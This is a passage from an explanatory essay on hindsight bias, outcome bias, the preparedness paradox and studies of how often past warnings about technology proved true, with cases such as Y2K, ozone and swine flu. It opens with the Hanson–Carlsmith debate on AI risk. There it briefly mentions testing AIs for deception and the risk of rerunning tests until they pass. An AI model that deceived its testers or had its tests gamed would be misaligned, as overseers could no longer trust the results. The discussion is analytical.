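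Hanson does defend the second step in his Quillette essay, arguing that companies will design AIs to think roughly like humans so that they fit into human jobs, and that law and competition will restrain AIs much as they restrain people. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because training an AI to fit into the economy may not give it humanlike values, and laws that protect humans may stop working if AIs hold most of the physical power. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought it missed a stronger point of Hanson's, that AIs may be no more likely to unite against humans than clever people are to unite against everyone else. Another replied that the result could be much the same for humans unless many of the AIs reliably shared human aims.

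Hanson's other defence is that human values will also change, so our descendants may be as alien to us as any AI. Carlsmith accepts that this is uncomfortable, and shares some of Hanson's unease about trying to control what later generations value. But if future humans would create a world that we would find worthless, that is a reason to worry about them as well, and it doesn't make AI any safer.

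### The same test for reassurance

An AI company has an interest in calling its product safe. If it would say this 95% of the time when the product was safe and 90% of the time when it was dangerous, its statement should lower a 10% estimate of the chance of danger only to about 9.5%. Someone who had lowered her estimate to 2% because of the statement should raise it back to 9.5%. She should not conclude that the product is dangerous, because a worthless reassurance is not evidence of danger. If the company also published its test results, she would have to judge those on their merits, just as she would a frightened critic's arguments.

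Hanson describes another example in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, where he writes that a simple faith that the distant future is "all science fiction" usually saves people from alarm about it. People would have that faith whether or not a particular danger was real, so by the standard of the debunking argument their calm is no evidence of safety. Hanson thinks such ignorance has helped progress, but in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* he worries that if many people raise the alarm before AI risk is an acute problem, the public will learn to treat such warnings as fearmongering and take them less seriously when the problem arrives.

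Both sides of a dispute over a single claim can accuse each other of bias. The psychologist in Quillette says that even a very powerful AI will have "whatever emotions we wish to give it", just as dogs have the temperament that people bred into them. A critic could dismiss this as the illusion of control, and the psychologist could dismiss the critic's doubts as an evolved distrust of strangers. Both might be right about the other's bias. Koçak and colleagues found that the same disagreement is central to the wider debate about catastrophe, in which optimists treat AI as something its makers design and pessimists treat it as something whose abilities and failures emerge in ways its makers cannot foresee. Hanson says that organisations can test their AIs in unusual situations, especially for deception. The results can help show whether makers can choose their AIs' goals, provided that nobody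 reruns the tests until they get the result they want.

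## How knowing the outcome changes the verdict on past fears

People who dread a new technology or are complacent about it don't yet know whether it will do harm, but those who judge them later do, and few can set that knowledge aside. Hindsight bias makes the outcome look more predictable than it was. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who put Barack Obama's chances of becoming president at about 60% in August 2008 and decided after he won that they had been at least 80%. Outcome bias is the separate error of judging the quality of a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew at the time.

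### A war with four endings

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who later worked on the 1978 survey of 30 technologies, measured hindsight bias by asking students in Israel about an obscure colonial war. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), the students read 150 words about the fighting between British troops and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. One group estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups did the same after reading a version that ended with a sentence stating which outcome had occurred. The stated outcome was different for each of these groups, so three of the four read a false one.

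| Outcome | Average estimate by students who didn't know the outcome | Average estimate by students who read that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four stories. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome occurred thought it more likely than people who hadn't, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed that the British had won gave much more weight to the sentence saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" than students who believed that the Gurkhas had won.

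Some of this could be sensible learning. A historian who knew of four such wars, two of them Gurkha victories, could reasonably raise his estimate above 50% on hearing of another Gurkha victory. Fischhoff therefore asked new students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Their estimates of its probability were still 9.2 points too high on average. When others had to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, their guesses were too high by 8.7 points. These errors can't be justified as learning from the outcome, because both tasks required the students to ignore it.

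People also misremember forecasts they actually made. In early 1972 Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. Participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not. In the same way, someone who gave IVF a 20% chance of causing deformities in 1971 might remember giving it 10%.

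### How strong the bias is

On average, knowing an outcome has a modest effect on how likely people think it was. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (*The hindsight bias*, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which is about the same size. With that difference, a typical person who knows the outcome judges it more likely than roughly 65% of people who don't. Both analyses found especially large effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, so the bias may be weaker for real events. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that the bias might change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the task and the type of outcome.

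Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists a successful replication in 2021, with 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60, and failed ones in 2024 and 2025. Two failures are weak evidence against so many earlier studies, but some readers of history may not have hindsight bias.

Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might. An experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* suggests that reconstruction can work. People who had judged an outcome in hindsight then had to judge it as if they didn't know what had happened, and their average estimate fell from 59% to 49%, a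 drop about as large as the usual bias. They may have recovered the earlier point of view, or they may just have realised that the researchers expected a lower number.

An outcome doesn't always look inevitable once it has happened, either. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. People can evidently misremember their forecasts and still recognize that the outcome surprised them.

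### How Americans remembered their fear of terrorism

Most research on hindsight bias uses stories that mean little to the participants. The attacks of 11 September 2001 let researchers study a danger that had frightened a whole country. *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) reports a November 2001 survey in which a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans estimated the chance of eight events in the next 12 months. Five concerned terrorism, such as being injured in an attack, and three were everyday risks, such as being a victim of other violent crime. Estimates of the terror risks, but not the everyday ones, were related to whether people were within 100 miles of the World Trade Center.

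The researchers surveyed Americans again in late 2002 and published the comparison as *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005). People now thought future attacks less likely than they had a year earlier, and their estimates had changed in ways that fitted their own experiences, which was reasonable. But according to *Emotions continue to influence Americans' reaction to 9/11* (2005), a news release about the study, they remembered having been more optimistic in 2001 than they were. The researchers then tried an intensive procedure to bring back the earlier perspective, and it failed.

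They also tested the effect of emotion by making some people more fearful and others angrier. Fear raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them. This was already known for predictions, but here the emotions also affected people's memories and their judgements of past risks. The angrier people remembered having been more optimistic in 2001, and the more fearful people remembered having been more pessimistic. Reliving the emotions of 2001 did not remove the hindsight bias.

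If the same is true of technology, an essay that makes readers angry at past alarmists may lower their estimate of the danger those people faced, without giving any facts about it. Readers may also have forgotten how worried they once were. Someone who was anxious about a new technology in her twenties may remember only mild interest, and then laugh at the same fear in an old newspaper. Fischhoff advises consulting historical records rather than memory when judging past decisions. He could detect the error in 2002 only because he had people's answers from 2001.

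For *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism* (2005), Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed 333 students at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania between 2002 and 2004. They asked the students to compare their current estimate of the risk of a terrorist attack on an airplane in the coming year with the estimate they remembered having before 11 September 2001. Only 43% said their current estimate was higher. The other 57% said it was the same or lower, which would mean that the deadliest terrorist attack in history had not raised their estimate.

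Insurers, at least, had changed their minds. Chicago's airports paid $125,000 for $750 million of cover before the attacks and $6.9 million for $150 million afterwards, so each dollar of cover cost about 276 times as much. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also use a simple model to show how much a rare disaster should change an estimate of risk. Someone who estimates a 1 in 200 chance of an attack in any month should lower that slightly, to 1 in 210, after a month without one. If an attack happens, the estimate should rise to 11 in 210, or about 5%.

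Stricter airport checks might have brought the risk back down, which would explain the students' answers. But when Viscusi and Zeckhauser asked about the space shuttle after the loss of *Columbia* in 2003, and specified that nobody had taken new precautions, 61% still said their estimate had not risen. The students also expected no fewer deaths from terrorism than their classmates did, which suggests they hadn't simply ignored the attacks. The most likely remaining explanation is that they exaggerated how much risk they had seen beforehand. Viscusi and Zeckhauser had no record of what the students believed before the attacks, though, so their evidence is weaker than Fischhoff's.

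In both surveys, people probably remembered their earlier opinion as closer to their present one than it was, even though the results seem to point in opposite directions. This made people forget some of their fear after a quiet year, and made them think after a disaster that they had seen more of the danger beforehand than they had.

### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

Hindsight bias would do less damage if people judged decisions only by the odds, but a 1988 study by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey suggests that outcomes also sway them. In one case, a doctor chose an operation that kills 8% of patients for a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. Some students read that the operation succeeded, others that the man died. All of them had the information that the doctor had, including the 8% risk, yet they rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient lived.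 Students whom the psychologists asked said that outcomes should not count in such ratings, but they let them count anyway. The samples were small. *Reply to IRSP decision letter*, by researchers who set out to repeat the study 35 years later, notes that many studies have found this outcome bias in other settings but few had directly checked the original.

Blame for failing to stop a disaster depends heavily on how bad the disaster was. In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) asked 60 students how the American government should budget against terrorism. Most chose to balance the likelihood of each attack against its consequences, and almost nobody chose to prioritize the attacks that would attract the most blame. Another 111 students rated how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent various attacks. They thought terrorists were more likely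 to use a truck bomb than a hijacked plane, but they would have blamed the government more for the plane, even when both attacks killed the same number of people. Across participants, judgments of blame and likelihood were almost unrelated.

Experts were not much better. McGraw and colleagues surveyed members of the Decision Analysis Society, many of whom weigh probabilities professionally. The members most wanted to spend money on guarding against the attacks for which they would blame the government most (an average correlation of 0.63), and likelihood mattered much less (0.23).

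In a final study, McGraw and colleagues showed some people a ranking of how likely each attack was. Those setting budgets gave higher priority to the likelier attacks, but those assigning blame ignored the ranking. Each group had only about 18 people, and the difference between budgets and blame narrowly missed statistical significance. If the difference is real, an official who ignores an unlikely danger for good reasons can't expect those reasons to protect her from blame after the attack.

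*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) includes legal decisions among the judgements that hindsight bias clouds. An Italian court may have shown this bias in 2012, when it convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after an earthquake killed more than 300 people in L'Aquila. The prosecutors said that the experts had assessed the risk carelessly and reassured the public, but did not claim that anyone could have predicted the earthquake. The experts' alleged carelessness would have been a fault even if no earthquake had followed, but nobody would have prosecuted them for it. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014.

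Hindsight can make a sensible decision look wrong whether or not the harm occurs. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if a harm is at least 15% likely. Officials put one danger at 20%, take the precaution, and later learn that the harm would not have happened even without it. In Fischhoff's experiments, reading that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its odds in readers' estimates. If the same happens here, the odds of safety rise from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, so the danger now looks only 11% likely and the precaution seems like a waste of money. The officials put another danger at 10% and leave it alone, and this time the harm occurs. Its odds double from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, so it now looks 18% likely and leaving it alone seems negligent. The officials made the right choice both times, but a critic who relied on the hindsight estimates would say they were wrong both times. Even a critic who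 had the original figures would judge them more harshly because of outcome bias.

An official who expects people to judge her decisions by their outcomes may spend too much on preventing the harms that would look worst in an inquiry. When a private citizen warns about a danger that doesn't occur, people will treat the warning as a reason to ignore her next one.

### Dangers that precautions removed

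The officials in the example knew that their precaution had made no difference. Usually nobody knows whether a precaution made a difference, and a successful one looks needless because the harm it prevented never happened. This effect is called the preparedness paradox.

The ozone layer is the clearer of two well-known cases. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the warning. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering, so a person born in 1990 may have heard of the ozone hole only as something people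 used to worry about.

We know quite well what would have happened without the treaty, because scientists understand the chemistry and had already measured some of the damage. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing, and by 2065 that world had lost about two thirds of its ozone. The result depends on the model and the assumed growth rate, but only a very large error would make the warning a false alarm.

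The year-2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer could read 2000 as 1900. One estimate, from the consultancy Gartner, put worldwide spending on repairs at between $300 billion and $600 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that they had fallen for a hoax.

Programmers who had done the repairs objected that their work was the reason little went wrong. They had found real faults in testing, and some of the faults they missed did harm. In England, a date error gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a Down's syndrome screening test. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin replied that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs answered that those places depended less on old computers and benefited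 from software that others had already corrected.

A small calculation shows why the quiet New Year proves so little by itself. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that the bug would cause a disaster if nobody fixed it, and that repairs would prevent 95% of such disasters. When nothing happens, her estimate that the danger was real should fall only to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) = 0.49.

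If she thought repairs would work only 20% of the time, her estimate of the chance that the danger was real should fall to 17%. The calm is therefore strong evidence against the danger only for someone who believed the repairs were mostly useless. Quiggin's comparison with unprepared countries is better evidence because repairs can't explain the calm there, although it would be stronger if those countries had relied on computers as much as the prepared ones.

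Both sides may be partly right, because the repairs involved many separate decisions. Fixing a bank's payment system could be worth almost any price, while replacing every office computer might cost more than waiting to see which ones failed. The public argument is mostly about whether the bug was "real", which doesn't settle how much of the money was well spent.

### Near misses

Luck can hide a danger as completely as a precaution can. On many space shuttle flights before 2003, foam broke off the fuel tank during launch, but the shuttle still landed safely. Engineers could see each flight as a warning that foam might one day hit something vital, or as proof that the shuttle could withstand it. In 2003, a piece of foam made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing during launch, and all seven astronauts died on the way home.

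The safe landings were only weak evidence of safety, since even with a 10% risk of disaster in each incident, there would be a 35% chance of getting through ten incidents without a disaster. Someone who worried from the start could have been mocked after every landing and still been right about the risk.

People also forget how close a near miss came to disaster. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* describes a field study and two laboratory experiments on attacks that almost succeeded. As time passed, people thought similar attacks were less likely, partly because the failed attempt came to seem less close to succeeding. Concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly, and new attempts revived it. Some decline in worry could be reasonable, since time without another attempt is mild evidence of safety, but time doesn't change how close the old attempt came to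 succeeding.

Nuclear war is the largest fear that hindsight can make look exaggerated. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A reader who knows that the Cold War ended without nuclear war may find its bomb shelters comical. Fischhoff points out that nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was zero, or that it was 98.6%. The peaceful outcome rules out only an estimate of 100%.

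### Harms that people stopped counting

Some predictions came true and still look foolish because later generations don't mind what happened, as the 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right* argues. One example is the fear of writing, which Komninou lists among the worries that preceded AI. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful because they would stop exercising their memories. Hardly anybody today can recite a long poem, so the king may have been right about memory. People who grew up with books consider that a small loss, and they remember his warning as an error.

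IVF has a similar history. Some early critics predicted that it would lead to stores of frozen embryos, parents choosing among embryos, and women carrying babies for others. All three now happen. The critics would say their warnings came true, but a couple who had a healthy child by one of these means would not describe it that way.

Later generations may have good reasons for accepting a technology that earlier critics opposed. They have lived with it, know its benefits, and may see that the old objection was mere squeamishness. But they also grew up in a world shaped by it, and people tend to prefer what they are used to. Today's approval shows that people adapted, but it does not refute the critics' values, just as it does not refute Kass's moral objections to IVF. A critic might have predicted that people would adapt, and might have regretted it.

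Changing values can also improve a worrier's reputation. In the early twentieth century, many educated people considered eugenics modern science and its opponents backward. The opponents now look perceptive, but in part because most people have come to share their values, not because they made more accurate forecasts.

### Which warnings people remember

Even accurate memories of individual warnings can give a false picture of past fears if people remember some kinds of warning more than others. The claim that trains travelling at 30 kilometres an hour would make passengers ill is easy to repeat because it is short, funny and self-explanatory. Few people would repeat a cautious engineer's warning from the same year that boilers might explode and should be inspected.

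Suppose 100 people warned about technologies that turned out well. Ninety made sober cases for a small risk, and ten said something absurd. If later writers repeat half of the absurd warnings and one in thirty of the sober ones, readers will meet five absurd warnings and three sober ones. Most of the failed warnings they know will be absurd, although only a tenth of the originals were. These figures are invented, but collections of amusing old prophecies, such as the one Feifer drew on, would tend to over-represent absurd warnings in this way even if every quotation were fair.

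Disasters draw attention to the people whose worries proved right. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, became a national heroine in 1962 because she had refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. One of her early concerns was that the drug might damage patients' nerves, and the full extent of the harm to unborn babies emerged later. She was right to insist on evidence. But other reviewers must have held up drugs that proved harmless, perhaps for equally good reasons, and they did not become famous for it. Some patients may have died because of those delays, though nobody can identify them.

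A warning can also turn out to be right largely by chance. If 1,000 people each predict a different disaster that has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of them will be right. Those ten will give interviews about how they predicted their disasters, and the other 990 will rarely mention their predictions. Nobody can tell from the interviews whether the ten had any skill.

Investigators face the same difficulty when a disaster did happen, because they know which warning to look for. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but full of conflicting meanings beforehand. American officials in 1941 had many other signals that pointed elsewhere, and these seem irrelevant now only because nothing came of them. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence says that in modern intelligence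 work, the analysts who gave a warning, the officials who received it and the overseers who later evaluate it all look back with hindsight, so none of them can judge neutrally what the others should have known.

Ridiculous warnings that proved wrong make worriers as a group look worse than they were, and celebrated warnings that proved right make them look better. We can't tell from anecdotes which effect is larger. Finding out would require a list of warnings compiled without regard to how they turned out. Even that list could not include a correct warning of human extinction, because no one would be left to compile it.

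## How often past warnings about technology proved right

Edward Lawless's 1977 study of public controversies over technology is the nearest thing to a list of warnings compiled without regard to their outcome. For his 2004 book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the sociologist Mazur took 31 health warnings from the study and asked which had turned out to be true. The warnings dated from 1948 to 1971 and covered subjects including DDT, nuclear weapons testing, birth control pills and the sweetener cyclamate. According to a review of the book in *Resources*, also titled *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings concerned a real threat to health and 13 did not.

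That is 58%, although the figure is rough. If the 31 were a random sample of all such warnings, the true share could easily be anywhere between about 40% and 75%. Even at 40%, a large share of the warnings would have proved right.

Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as warnings from government officials or citizen advocates. A warning was also more likely to be true if it didn't come during a run of other health scares. Heavy promotion by journalists or campaigners was unrelated to whether a warning proved true. Mazur had earlier proposed that the amount of coverage by itself makes people afraid. If he was right both times, heavy coverage is one of the main things that spreads a fear, but it doesn't help predict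 whether the fear is justified.

These patterns are only suggestive, because Mazur found them in 31 cases and had no second set to test them on. He also judged truth by later scientific opinion, which may favour warnings that began in mainstream science. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT lacked both marks of a true warning, yet DDT did harm a wide range of wildlife. She had some scientific training but wrote *Silent Spring* as a journalist and a citizen, and the book appeared soon after a true alarm over thalidomide and a false one over weedkiller on cranberries.

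Warnings from officials and advocates could also be worth acting on, even though Mazur's ratio implies that fewer than half of them were true. If, for illustration, only 30% were true, that would still be far above the 4% break-even point in the earlier example.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested the common complaint that the precautionary principle leads to needless rules. The principle holds that regulators should sometimes act on a suspected danger before science has confirmed it. The researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 warnings that somebody had already dismissed, most of them from a handful of works, including Mazur's. They then compared each one with later scientific reviews. Hansen and Tickner presented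 the results again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in a 2013 report from the European Environment Agency.

A case counted as a *regulatory false positive* if regulators had suspected a risk and acted against it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four of the 88 cases qualified.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
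|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Asbestos in schools |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Two of the four, swine flu and a disease of maize called Southern corn leaf blight, were natural dangers, so only two were needless regulations of a technology. In 1977 American authorities required a cancer warning on saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does not do so in humans. In 1968 American regulators withdrew one of their approvals for food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. The Food and Drug Administration approved no further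 uses until the 1980s, after the World Health Organization had reviewed the evidence and found the food safe. Hansen and Tickner think the regulators' first response was reasonable in both cases, given what they knew.

They are almost as forgiving of the swine flu warning. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and every known new strain had been followed by a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The flu did not come back, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because of reports linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

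The rule for when a precaution pays gives a rough idea of whether Ford was right. The flu pandemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion. If vaccination could have halved a loss of that size (an assumption), spending $135 million was worthwhile as long as the chance of a pandemic was above

0.135 / (0.5 × 7) = 3.9%.

Lawsuits later increased the cost to about $220 million, which raises the break-even point to about 6%, and the deaths linked to the vaccine would raise it further. An official in March 1976 could easily have put the chance of a pandemic above that. But one member of the government's advisory committee suggested a cheaper option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the flu reappeared. The committee never properly discussed the idea. Some officials thought that distributing the vaccine would then take too long. Ford's programme responded to a false alarm,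 but its main fault may have been the neglect of that alternative.

### The dispute over what counts as real

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of the study but objected to how Hansen and colleagues decided that a risk was real. According to Cox, they treated statistical associations as known causes, and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. For example, they took an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the dioxin in it was dangerous. They also counted a company's contamination of its own product (presumably the benzene in Perrier water) as evidence of a real risk. Cox argued that researchers could label even a nonexistent risk as real by these standards, which might explain why Hansen and colleagues found so few false positives.

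Cox (2012), in *Improving Causal Inferences in Risk Analysis*, later argued more broadly that some health risk assessments are demonstrably biased towards false positives. If so, anyone who checks old alarms against official assessments, as Hansen and colleagues did, may count some false alarms as real.

Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the full list so others could try. They still think there are few genuine false positives. They also suggest that some companies deliberately portray real risks as false alarms, and the 88 cases include the claim that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer.

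Cox's objection casts more doubt on the 28 real risks than on the four false positives. If the evidence of harm in one of the 28 cases is weak, that case becomes unresolved, and it counts as a false positive only if someone can also show with high confidence that the activity was safe. This is rarely possible. For example, when Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

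Mazur seems to have demanded less proof of safety than Hansen and Tickner did. He thinks research does not support the claim that electromagnetic fields from power lines noticeably increase leukaemia, while they list the fields as unresolved. They also list the cranberry alarm as unresolved, though the review of Mazur's book calls it false.

### How the counting rule changes the result

Counts of regulatory false positives leave out false alarms that never led to regulation. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Large studies found no link. Fear led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but health agencies kept recommending it, so Hansen and colleagues classified the case as an unregulated alarm. That makes sense in a study of whether regulators overreact, but it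 leaves out one of the clearest false alarms of recent decades when the question is whether people overestimate danger.

But not all of the 11 unregulated alarms were false. One was about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device whose maker stopped selling it in 1974 after some women who became pregnant while using it died of infections.

The rate of false alarms depends heavily on which of the 88 cases are counted. Every row of the table below except the first leaves out the 13 cases in which critics had considered only part of a risk or one risk traded off against another.

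| Counting rule | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 88 cases, with only the four false positives counted as false | 4 of 88 | 5% |
| Only the real risks and the four false positives | 4 of 32 | 13% |
| Add the unregulated alarms, and treat them all as false | 15 of 43 | 35% |
| Add the unresolved cases, and treat them all as false | 47 of 75 | 63% |

The last row is surely too high, because some of the unresolved dangers will turn out to be real. The first row is too low because its total includes the unresolved cases, none of which can count as false. Having many unresolved cases therefore makes the critics' complaint look weaker than it is.

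People may also have exaggerated a risk that turned out to be real. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as real because it damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. But the government assessment they rely on found no known damage to most forest ecosystems. Someone who had expected acid rain to kill half of America's forests would have been badly wrong, and the case would still count as a true warning. Their treatment of nuclear power has a similar problem. They reject the claim that excessive fear stopped Americans from building reactors, partly on the grounds that reactors had become too expensive. Cost may well explain why construction stopped, but it has no bearing on whether people had overestimated the danger of an accident.

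### Where the lists come from

Hansen and colleagues began with cases that critics of regulation had picked as their best examples of overreaction, so it is striking that the evidence persuaded the three researchers that about a third of the dangers were real. But a list of alleged overreactions cannot show how often regulators overreact, because it leaves out the precautions that nobody complained about.

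It also cannot support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that false positives are few compared with misses. Their misses come mainly from an earlier European Environment Agency volume (2001), whose editors deliberately collected cases where early warnings had led to no action. The editors also invited industry representatives to send in examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones. Still, comparing a collection of misses with a collection of alleged false alarms does not show which is more common.

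Popular histories have the same difficulty. Pessimists Archive grew out of the same project as Feifer's podcast and also focuses on technologies that turned out well. Andrew Ng praised its newspaper clippings for documenting alarm over "many beneficial innovations", such as bicycles, lifts and radio. *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed* (Vickers, Mokyr and Ziebarth, 2016) bases the conclusion in its title on earlier anxieties about technological change. Mazur's result concerns a different set of fears, about particular health hazards, so both results can be right.

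Books about vindicated experts have the opposite bias. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's *Warnings* is largely about people who foresaw disasters and were ignored. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blog review of the book, credits Clarke and Eddy with above-average skill at choosing which warnings to investigate, but doubts that they explained how they chose. If readers can't reproduce the selection, they can't use it to work out how often warnings prove right.

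Lawless's list is less biased than any of these because he finished it before the truth of many warnings was clear. His team found more than 200 episodes in which news about a technology had alarmed people, and studied 45 that were meant to be representative. However, they did not follow strict criteria, and they left out routine accidents and dangers at work. The list also contains only alarms that attracted public attention, so it would miss dangers that regulators dealt with quietly and foolish warnings that no newspaper printed. Nobody knows which kind of omission is more common, so Mazur's 58% could be too high or too low.

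### Predictions of ruin

Predictions that technology will destroy civilisation are much more extreme than warnings about sweeteners and vaccines, and need separate treatment. Ben Landau-Taylor reviews a century of them in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). He argues that such fears first became popular after the First World War and that each new one lasts about twenty or thirty years. People then drift away, usually because they tire of waiting, not because anyone has refuted the argument.

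The essay is a useful history, but some of its details are wrong. It quotes "Prime Minister" Clement Attlee in a parliamentary debate of 1932, when he was in opposition; he became prime minister in 1945. The quotation still fits Landau-Taylor's account, because Attlee said that civilisation would be wiped out unless governments found a way to restrain air warfare. Stanley Baldwin, who had been prime minister, predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, with air power doing more of the damage than any other force. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* describes a similar mood in the 1920s, when people had just lived through a world war and a pandemic.

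The war Baldwin had warned of began in 1939. Bombers devastated London, Dresden and Tokyo, but civilisation survived. Politicians had correctly foreseen the bombing of cities but overestimated its effects. British planners also greatly overestimated the deaths, and their forecast is one of the few old fears that can be compared directly with the outcome. Before the war they expected that sixty days of bombing might kill 600,000 people, but German air attacks killed about 60,000 in Britain over the whole war. Shelters and evacuation account for some of the difference, and Germany also dropped fewer bombs than the planners had assumed.

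The prediction of famine failed more completely. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million. New varieties of wheat and rice raised harvests, and governments and charities had paid for some of that work because they feared hunger. Even if that work averted a larger famine, it does not excuse Ehrlich's error, because he had written that the deaths would come whatever emergency programmes anybody started.

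Most of the other predictions in the essay have never been properly tested. Nobody built the "cobalt bomb" that Leo Szilard thought could spread lethal fallout around the world. Nor has there been a large nuclear war to test the prediction of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Landau-Taylor says that the models behind this prediction have done badly against real fires. Burning oil wells in Kuwait in 1991 did not push soot into the stratosphere as some scientists had feared, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared sooner than models predicted. He does not mention that sunlight warmed the Canadian smoke and lifted it much higher, a process that is part of the theory of nuclear winter. Scientists still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce.

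*The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned that growth would run into physical limits within about a hundred years, or by roughly 2072. Landau-Taylor is right that metals, food and fossil fuels are more abundant than when the book appeared, and this counts against its reasoning, but the date has not passed. Global warming has proceeded much as scientists said it would, though some more dramatic predictions, such as the early flooding of coastal cities, have failed.

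He also claims that "the normal operation of industry" solved pollution, but says a few sentences later that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory in the 1970s. If governments did this because people were worried, the cleaner air is another example of the preparedness paradox, like the recovering ozone layer.

The largest disagreement is about nuclear war. Landau-Taylor sees no widely accepted expert case that it would end civilisation, and thinks people would rebuild even after a war that killed a hundred million. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the American think tank CSIS, treats nuclear weapons as the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. It estimates that a war fought with thousands of them a few decades ago would have killed hundreds of millions of people and destroyed entire economies. They disagree partly about how much destruction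 counts as the end of civilisation. Eighty years without a nuclear war provide no evidence about what such a war would do, so they cannot settle the dispute.

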